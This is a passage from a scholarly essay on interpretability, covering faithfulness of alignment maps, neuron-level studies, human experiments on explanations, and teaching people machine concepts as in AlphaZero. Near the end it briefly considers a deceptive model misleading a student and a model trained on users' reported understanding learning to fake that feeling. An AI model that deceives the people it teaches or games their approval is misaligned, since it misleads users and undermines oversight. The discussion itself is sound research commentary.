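Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. They say such a network implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense, because the map gives researchers real control over the network. But a network can implement an algorithm that is not a good explanation of what the network does.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that solves the equality task with two internal values, one for whether the left pair matches and one for the final answer. It has no separate value for whether the right pair matches, but we can work this out, since the right pair matches exactly when the two values agree. However, we can't change the result for the left pair and keep the result for the right pair the same without also changing the final answer. Most people would probably deny that this circuit checks the right pair, and Geiger, Harding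 and Icard think this is really a judgement about good explanations.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation should help us predict behaviour we haven't yet seen. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. An algorithm is likely to support such predictions if the network encodes it in parts native to how the network works, and unlikely to if finding it takes a contrived map. They cite a study in which variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle new versions of a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The failure of Sutter and colleagues' map on new names also supports their view.

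This is good advice for anyone who has to learn a map from a sample, but it still depends partly on what the interpreter knows. The map in the theorem works for every possible input, so an interpreter who knew how the network responds to all of them would have no new inputs left to test it on. Generalisation excludes contrived maps only for interpreters who haven't seen all of the network's behaviour. Geiger, Harding and Icard would not object, since they think good explanations suit the "goals, interests, limitations, and background information" of the people who use them.

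They also want explanations to predict how a network will change with further training. This may be a better test for the view that faithfulness is a fact about the model, because the result doesn't depend on who the interpreter is. If we keep a map fixed and train the network a little more, a contrived map will probably stop working, while one that follows the network's own parts is more likely to keep working.

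### Whose limit is it?

If unrestricted maps make faithfulness empty, we have to restrict them, and the restriction could describe an interpreter. V would then contain whatever that interpreter can compute, much as Barbiero and colleagues include a user's computing power in their definition of interpretability. An account would be faithful for some readers and not for others. The researcher who thinks that the network triples a and doubles b would be right for readers who can use any reversible formula and wrong for readers who can only rotate. This is compatible with Sutter and colleagues' advice to choose between maps case by case. But defining faithfulness this way would be a serious concession for anyone who thinks that it has nothing to do with readers.

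The restriction could instead describe how networks store information. Each layer of a network can perform only simple operations on the output of the layer before it. If a unit in the next layer of network A can only check whether the hidden value is above some threshold, it is a one-cut reader and can get at most 0.31 bits about whether the bits differ. The same kind of unit in network B can get the full bit. If a map makes finer distinctions than the later layers can, it attributes information to the network that the network cannot use. This gives researchers a reason unrelated to human abilities to prefer linear maps, because a layer starts by adding up weighted activations.

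On this account, the limited reader is still there, but it is part of the network, and its limits don't depend on anyone studying the network. This seems to be the best way to defend the view that faithfulness is a fact about the model. It isn't yet a definition, because someone has to decide how many later layers count as the reader. Twenty layers can do far more than two units and another layer, which can make two cuts.

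Recent work on neurons bears on which restriction is right. If each neuron does one job, researchers can read the network without an alignment map, so they need not worry that the map is performing the computation they attribute to the network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this is mostly true. He and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. By contrast, the OpenAI project he started found in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

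Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed this up on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. On each run, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's main group of neurons, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Using their descriptions of individual neurons, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. This test was fairly easy, though, because the comparison was with random text.

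Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic studied what neurons contribute to a model's output, rather than what activates them, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. These results are better evidence about storage than a description of what activates a neuron, because they concern what the rest of the network receives.

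There is also evidence against reading neurons directly. In the equality network, researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons until they rotated the activations, and in Sutter and colleagues' experiments the map that left the neurons' activations unchanged generally did worst. These were small networks trained for a single task, so they may differ from large language models. But language models also seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, patterns that nobody could see by looking at one neuron at a time. If different kinds of information need different maps, a single restriction may not suit the whole network.

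inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. This makes a large model harder for a person to read, but it isn't a reason to think that neurons are the wrong units. Other critics doubt the broader claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, thinks that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still a mystery.

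Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that his percentages depend on what one counts as "one thing". For example, one of Shone and Dunlap's neurons pushes a language model towards the word "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if we go by what activates it, but only one if we go by what it adds to the output. If the later layers are the reader, the second answer is the relevant one, because they receive the same contribution in both cases. But anyone predicting when the neuron will be active needs to know about both the program and the Gospel.

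## What people must be able to do before an explanation helps them

A label that mentions John the Ripper doesn't much help someone who has never heard of the program, even if the label describes the neuron accurately. If interpretability depends on competence, experiments should show the same explanation of the same model helping some people and not others.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in an experiment with 200 people. Participants looked at graphs of a quantity that changes over time and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. A heatmap on each graph highlighted the part the AI had supposedly used. The researchers had invented both the data and the AI's decisions, so they knew which part mattered and could control how wrong the heatmaps were. One group's heatmaps matched the right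 part completely, and the other groups' overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without it.

People did worse with an overlap of 70% than with completely correct heatmaps, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Performance dropped because fewer people predicted well, rather than because everyone got slightly worse. Only some of the 51 people who received completely correct heatmaps did much better than guessing, so even a perfectly faithful explanation was intelligible to some of them and not to others.

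Baer and colleagues randomly assigned people to heatmaps but not to levels of skill, so the successful participants may have been more able or may just have tried harder. Other studies suggest that a reader may need knowledge of the subject, knowledge of the explanation method, enough working memory, and the ability to tell when the explanation doesn't apply. Researchers have rarely manipulated any of these directly, and have mostly observed them or varied the explanation instead.

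### Knowing the subject

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people from wrong explanations. In an experiment by Morrison and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues describe, people identified birds with an AI's help. Wrong explanations led to more mistakes, particularly among non-experts. An expert can presumably see that an explanation doesn't fit the bird in the picture. But the researchers didn't assign expertise at random, so other differences between experts and non-experts may account for this result.

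Prior knowledge may also affect how much detail people want. Fürnkranz and colleagues report a 2011 study in which 100 students compared models from two domains. The students found larger models more comprehensible for labour data, which the researchers expected them to know something about, and smaller models more comprehensible for contact lens data. In a 1993 study, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. But the 2011 study varied the subject matter rather than the students' knowledge of it, and the two datasets may have differed in other ways. Some explanations are useful only to people who already know a great deal. According to Bau Lab's *Week 10*, the four people who studied new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero were all grandmasters.

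Expertise can also make people look like better interpreters than they are. Suppose a diagnostic model is right 95% of the time. A doctor who always makes the correct diagnosis would correctly predict the model's output 95% of the time by giving their own diagnosis, without reading the explanation. This is why Baer and colleagues used invented data, which nobody could know anything about in advance.

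### Knowing the method

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, whom one would expect to understand explanation methods. The researchers gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with charts from one of two popular tools. The first builds a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The second, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

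The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart for age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

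Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Everyone had access to a tutorial, but only 2% to 6%, depending on the chart, could accurately say what the scores on its axis meant, and about half didn't know or were wrong. Some participants, chosen at random, saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. They were less confident in the model than the other participants, but just as confident in the explanations and just as willing to deploy the model. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately. This is some evidence that knowledge of the method helps, but experienced people may differ from beginners in other ways.

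Sometimes the missing knowledge is much more basic. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which seemed more plausible. They collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. Length made no difference for rules about traffic accidents or films, but people found longer rules more plausible when they were about the quality of life in cities (a correlation of 0.20 between length and plausibility) or poisonous mushrooms (0.37).

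One possible reason is that they misread the word "and". A party for "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, whereas a rule about mushrooms with a white veil and a silky stalk applies only to mushrooms with both. When the researchers added test questions about this, the correlation disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. Adding the questions comes close to manipulating competence, but it also changed who took part, because the share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Nobody had to apply the rules either, so the experiment measured what people find convincing, which may differ from what they can use.

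Even people who understand an explanation method may not learn much from its explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and screened them for understanding of the explanations they would see. The students predicted a model's outputs, studied explanations and predicted again. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted people's incomes. The models were wrong on half of the test items, so a student who gave the true answer every time would have scored 50%.

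The experiment compared five methods:

- LIME, the method from the example of the wolves and huskies.
- Anchor, which gives a condition under which the model nearly always produces the same output.
- Prototypes, which point to a similar known example.
- A series of small edits that changes the output.
- A combination of all four.

LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Prototypes raised accuracy by about 10 points, from 63%, when students had to predict how the model would respond to an edited input. No other method clearly helped, though the margins of error were wide. Even these two results are somewhat uncertain, because Hase and Bansal report twenty such comparisons, and on average one in twenty would pass the usual significance test by chance.

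### Keeping it in mind

The first experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had 1,250 online participants. Most of them had to guess the prices a model would predict for New York flats. They all saw the same eight facts about each flat, and the model made the same predictions for everyone, so only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw a formula with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw a formula with eight inputs or no formula at all.

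People with the two-input formula made the best guesses, and people with the eight-input formula made the worst, behind even those who had no formula. The longer formula was completely faithful, and anyone with a calculator and enough time could have used it to work out the exact answer. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 other people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the only cause.

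The most likely explanation is that few people can do eight multiplications in their heads. But participants were paid the same whatever they answered, so some may have decided that the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also varied the load on people's working memory, not its capacity. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the evidence about memory is self-reported. The students could not look back at the explained examples while they made their predictions, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

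These components of competence can't be fully separated. Doshi-Velez and Kim's clinician, who takes in autism and ADHD as one "cognitive chunk", has more room in working memory because she knows the subject. An estate agent might manage the eight-input formula better than most people for the same reason.

### Noticing the exception

The model of flat prices added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants saw the model's prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who had seen a formula gave estimates closer to the model's prediction than people who had not.

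The people without a formula guessed too low when asked what the model would predict for this flat, apparently because they assumed that it would take the odd layout into account. That mistake may have kept their own estimates down, so they seem to have been partly right for the wrong reason. A formula can therefore make people better at predicting a model but worse at correcting it.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the harm from seeing a formula disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the flat itself. They tested this on another 800 people, half of whom saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but there was no significant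 difference when there was one.

This is the clearest manipulation of a reader's competence in these studies, because the warning was assigned at random while the flat and the model stayed the same. The warning also gave people very little new information. Everyone could already see how many bedrooms the flat had, and anyone with the formula could see that it didn't use the number of bedrooms.

An explanation can also stop applying when the input changes. In one item from Hase and Bansal, the model had judged a review positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the output for an edited review that said "teary" instead. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no guidance about the new one, which the model judged negative. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 predictions for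 this item were right.

A warning may not help people who don't know what to do with it. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how often each rule about films had been right and how many films it covered. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is much less reliable, because one film more or less would change it by almost two points. Participants tended to prefer rules with higher percentages, but the number of films didn't affect their preferences. The researchers varied whether people received this information, but not whether they knew why it mattered.

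### Predicting a language model

More recent experiments have applied prediction tests to language models. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a small language model that sorts texts into categories. The paper's method, ECO-Concept, trains the model to base its decisions on 20 concepts and highlights the words that belong to each. During training, larger language models check whether the concepts make sense. In the test, 24 people first sorted beer reviews and news articles themselves. They then predicted the model's output using explanations from ECO-Concept or one of three older methods, and rated their confidence.

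| Explanation | Accuracy, beer reviews | Confidence, beer reviews | Accuracy, news | Confidence, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

The differences between the best methods are tiny. Each kind of text had 60 answers, three for each of 20 texts, and ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel on beer reviews by one answer. A bigger problem is that people saw the explanation of the same decision they had to predict, including how much each concept counted towards each category. They may have taken the answer from the explanation, which would not help them with a new review. Hase and Bansal had avoided this by testing people on different inputs from the ones explained.

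*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares how accurately people predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of a question with and without GPT-4's explanations. It also gives language models the same task to test whether they are good substitutes for human participants. This needs checking because such substitutes are now common. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a substitute with the same architecture as the model being explained. Such a substitute may easily use an explanation that a person would lose track of.

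### Feeling sure

On beer reviews, every kind of explanation in the table made people more accurate and less confident. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had given its output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Students rated the combination of all four methods among the best, but it did not clearly help them predict.

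Still, the feeling of understanding sometimes reflects actual understanding. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, data scientists who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. In the heatmap experiment, people's ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were completely correct.

These results would make sense if people can often tell whether they follow an explanation but not whether it is faithful to the model. The data scientists had to answer questions about what the charts showed, so following the charts was enough. Someone who follows an inaccurate heatmap will still mispredict the model, and following it gives them no sign that it is inaccurate. This is only a conjecture, since the studies differ in many other respects.

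Trout's advice not to trust the feeling of understanding therefore looks sound, and researchers should measure performance instead. They also have to choose which kind, because Baer and colleagues found that some people who predicted the AI's decisions accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. If understanding is a skill, as de Regt thinks, it seems to be several skills, and people can have one without the others.

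### If everyone had failed

These experiments show that how intelligible an explanation is depends on who interprets it, which supports the claim that "interpretable" has no definite meaning until someone specifies an interpreter. They can't settle whether an explanation that nobody understands is still an explanation.

In an example from Erasmus and colleagues, Sally understands an explanation that John doesn't. The participants who saw completely correct heatmaps but did no better than guessing are like John. Both sides can agree that these participants had an explanation, so their scores don't support either position.

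Even if all 200 people had failed, the dispute would not be settled. Defenders of the ontic account would say that the explanation was there and everyone had missed it. Their opponents could say that it was not an explanation, or that a 201st person might have understood it. Testing more people would not settle the dispute, because it is about every possible competent subject.

It would be more useful to bring back the people who failed, teach a random half of them what the successful participants seem to have known, and test everyone again. If only the taught half improved, the researchers would have raised their competence without changing the explanation.

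## Whether an interpreter can learn concepts it lacks

People who failed with correct heatmaps could in principle learn from the participants who succeeded. But if a model uses a concept that no person has, nobody can teach it to them. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised both Lee and the commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think nobody yet understands the general idea behind the move.

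On the ontic view, the explanation of that move is in the program, but people haven't found it. If interpretability is relative to an audience, the program is not yet interpretable for us. On the functional view, another program may already be a good enough interpreter. If an explanation needs a possible competent subject, whether the move has an explanation depends largely on whether anyone could ever acquire the concept.

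### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the set of concepts a machine has C<sub>M</sub> and the set its human interpreter has C<sub>H</sub>. If C<sub>H</sub> includes all of C<sub>M</sub>, the interpreter already has every concept she needs. If not, she may be able to learn some of the missing concepts with effort or a good explanation. The rest form the set C<sub>A</sub> of alien concepts, which matter to the machine's computation but nobody can translate into human terms or make comprehensible.

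But people can learn a concept without translating it. A toddler learns the word "red" from examples and correction, not from a translation into words she already knows, much as Wittgenstein's pupil was supposed to learn to add 2. So a concept with no human translation is alien only if people can't learn it this way either.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that there are few or no alien concepts, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, provided its implicit knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have as much time as they need and can use concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form, and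 that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to universal computation, an analogy they take from the physicist David Deutsch. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps a mind above some threshold can likewise understand whatever any other mind in its class understands. They give no argument for this, and they leave it to others to define the class.

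The analogy supports the principle less than it may seem to. A large language model does roughly a hundred billion multiplications to produce one word. A person who took ten seconds over each could do them all in about 30,000 years, so people already have universality in the computer's sense. But at the end she would know little more than someone with a printout of the weights. If time is unlimited, the interpreter is also once again the imaginary reader with endless patience, for whom every model is interpretable. The principle would be more useful with a limit on how much time and help people may have.

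### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that only a machine had and teach them to people. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without imitating human games. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

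Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and assume that each one corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, the search gives a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Let z<sub>t</sub> be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and w<sub>t</sub> its activations at the same point in a rejected line. A candidate concept is a vector v such that

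v · z<sub>t</sub> ≥ v · w<sub>t</sub> for every t.

At every step, the concept is then at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one. For something AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero. A vector of all zeros also meets the conditions as printed, so the actual calculation presumably required some margin between the two lines.

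Most of the candidate concepts were no use for teaching, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of those positions and was tested on the rest. Training on these positions improved students more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

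The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, although the human positions were no less varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in each set of games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better than the human ones did, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of candidates survived both filters. However, the test only covers what people play, and someone might understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

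Four grandmasters then took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
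| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a more natural square. The grandmaster had put the bishop on that square straight away. But the pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which lets AlphaZero give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. This grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

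Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If we treat the 13 concepts as separate observations, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is much less certain than reported.

A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group for the grandmasters, such as players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or who studied lines unrelated to the concepts. The AI students had a comparison of this kind. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may have taught the players only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, but think the second is less likely to affect players at this level because they look for unusual ideas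 all the time. They call the study a proof of concept.

The scores may also understate what the players learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles but didn't trust it and chose another.

It is also hard to say what the players learned. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for another concept have in common. If the grandmasters did learn something, they can use a concept that nobody can put into words. That fits de Regt's idea that understanding is a skill. Getting better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in new positions is also an improvement in simulatability.

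The experiment gives some evidence that a concept can be missing from human play without being alien. It can't show that AlphaZero has no alien concepts, because the researchers looked for concepts that a student could learn. They chose world-class players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts, and they didn't test anyone weaker. If they were right, "human-understandable" can mean understandable to only a few people.

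### New words for a machine's concepts

Chess players can learn a concept from examples without having a name for it, but they would struggle to discuss it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new words for machine concepts, partly because existing words are misleading. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim prefer to call the neuron's concept sentiment<sub>M</sub>, with M for machine, to remind people that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has studied.

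One could object that a long enough description in ordinary words would work as well as a new word. Those who propose new words reply that we could also describe a house each time instead of saying "house", but this would be tedious and we could not form words like "houseboat". This reply shows that new words are convenient, not that people need them to understand. Those who make it also concede that someone can refer to a concept without knowing what it means.

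They propose a way to give a language model such a word. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers add a made-up word, use it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and adjust only that word's embedding until the model gives the kind of answer they want.

In one experiment, the new word stood for the kind of answer that the model Gemma scores highly. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely" good answer, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for an "extremely not" good one. One answer to the "extremely" prompt was effusive, and one to the "extremely not" prompt was a refusal. These results show something about Gemma's standards, but people might have learned as much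 by sorting its answers by score.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, very short or wrong ones, and asked Gemma what the words meant. They then replaced each word in the request with Gemma's explanation of it and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples this closed. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap, longer descriptions compiled from Gemma's replies closed 83%, and the best one-word synonyms closed 39%.

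Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. For a word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma suggested "lack". Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, but when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap. It also shortened the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

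The test thus measures whether an account works for a language model, and an account that passes might still mislead a person. For the word that produced wrong answers, the compiled description called for random words, cut-off sentences and spelling mistakes. It closed 127% of the gap, presumably because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. But a reader would expect the trained word to produce gibberish, when it was trained on answers that were simply incorrect.

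Nearly all these experiments also used concepts that people already had, which made the results easy to check. The main exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the trained word, and 28% of the time when given only examples in the prompt. Gemma had learned something about which answers Gemini rates as more probable, but the experiment didn't test whether any person had.

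### Models as teachers

Models can also lack words that people use, because people coin new ones. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation quality on average.

*Position* (Ayonrinde, 2025) treats interpretability as two-way communication. A good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated, and Ayonrinde thinks mechanistic research has concentrated on faithfulness. The paper proposes two ways to use a model's representations to teach people new concepts. Judging by their names, Pre-Explanation Learning teaches the concepts before the explanation, and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation teaches them through questions and answers. Both assume the interpreter's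 competence can grow, whereas most of the definitions that mention an interpreter take it as fixed.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model itself do the teaching. Over a long conversation, it would learn what the user knows and where she is confused, and use this to help her understand the model. For example, a chess program that could talk might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It could then introduce a new word for one of its concepts, set puzzles just beyond her ability, and answer her questions. The grandmasters, by contrast, could only study lines AlphaZero had already worked out.

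The example is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues admit several limits to the approach. A conversation may miss important behaviour, so they think methods that inspect the model directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. The approach also relies on a cooperative model, and a deceptive one could mislead its student. They suggest questioning a model while altering its internal states, so that its answers have to fit what researchers observe. The approach is also hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change the lesson and people may be unable to check superhuman knowledge directly.

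Another danger is that the model could mislead a student without intending to. A teacher who knows exactly what a student believes also knows which wrong answer she would find convincing. If training rewarded the model when users said they understood, it might learn to produce the feeling of understanding that Trout warned about. The student's understanding therefore needs a test that the model doesn't grade, such as whether she can predict what the model will do in new cases.

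### Would another learner form the same concepts?

People would have fewer new concepts to learn if machines tended to arrive at human concepts on their own. John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a result of this kind in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent, such as the bias of a bent coin, is a variable that people don't observe directly but that helps explain what they do observe.

Suppose Alice and Bob study 2,000 tosses of the coin. Let X<sub>1</sub> be the first thousand and X<sub>2</sub> the second. Alice's latent, the coin's bias, is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

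- Mediation: once she knows the bias, X<sub>1</sub> tells her nothing more about X<sub>2</sub>.
- Redundancy: she can work out the bias from X<sub>1</sub> alone or from X<sub>2</sub> alone.

The coin meets the redundancy condition only approximately, since a thousand tosses usually reveal the bias to within about three percentage points. Bob thinks about the coin's shape instead. If the shape also satisfies mediation, and he and Alice agree on the probability of every sequence of tosses, then her latent is a function of his, so anyone who knows the shape could in principle calculate the bias.

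The proof is short if the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals some function f(X<sub>1</sub>) and also some function g(X<sub>2</sub>). Once we fix Bob's latent, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent, so f(X<sub>1</sub>) and g(X<sub>2</sub>) are independent. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds under small departures from the conditions, and that without further assumptions no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

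The argument is elegant, but its conditions exclude many interesting cases. AlphaZero and a grandmaster don't make the same predictions about who will win, so the theorem doesn't apply to positions where AlphaZero's predictions are better. The redundancy condition can also fail. For example, nobody can tell whether two random bits differ by looking at only one of them. The theorem also establishes only that a translation exists, and finding it could be as hard as reading an encrypted message without the key.

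The evidence for convergence is mixed. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it was trained without human games. The result is striking because nothing in the training rewarded AlphaZero for resembling people. Still, McGrath and colleagues were largely looking for concepts they already had, and predicting a concept from activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

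In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. They checked whether pictures that are close together in a vision model have captions that are close together in a language model. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues say it is unclear whether the remaining difference is mostly noise.

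Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that larger models will close the gap between human and machine concepts. The two may have seemed to converge while machines were catching up with human abilities, but a machine that surpasses us can do things we don't know how to do. They also note that small changes to a prompt that make no difference to a human reader can completely change a model's response. The extra directions in AlphaZero's games give their view some support.

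Machines might also converge on concepts that people don't share. "Lack" shortened the answers of both Gemma and Gemini, but few people asked for "a lack answer" would guess that it should be short. Both models come from Google, however, and may have learned from similar data. If all competent learners shared a concept, it would matter much less which one we chose as the interpreter, and an explanation that worked for Gemini would have a good chance of working for a person.
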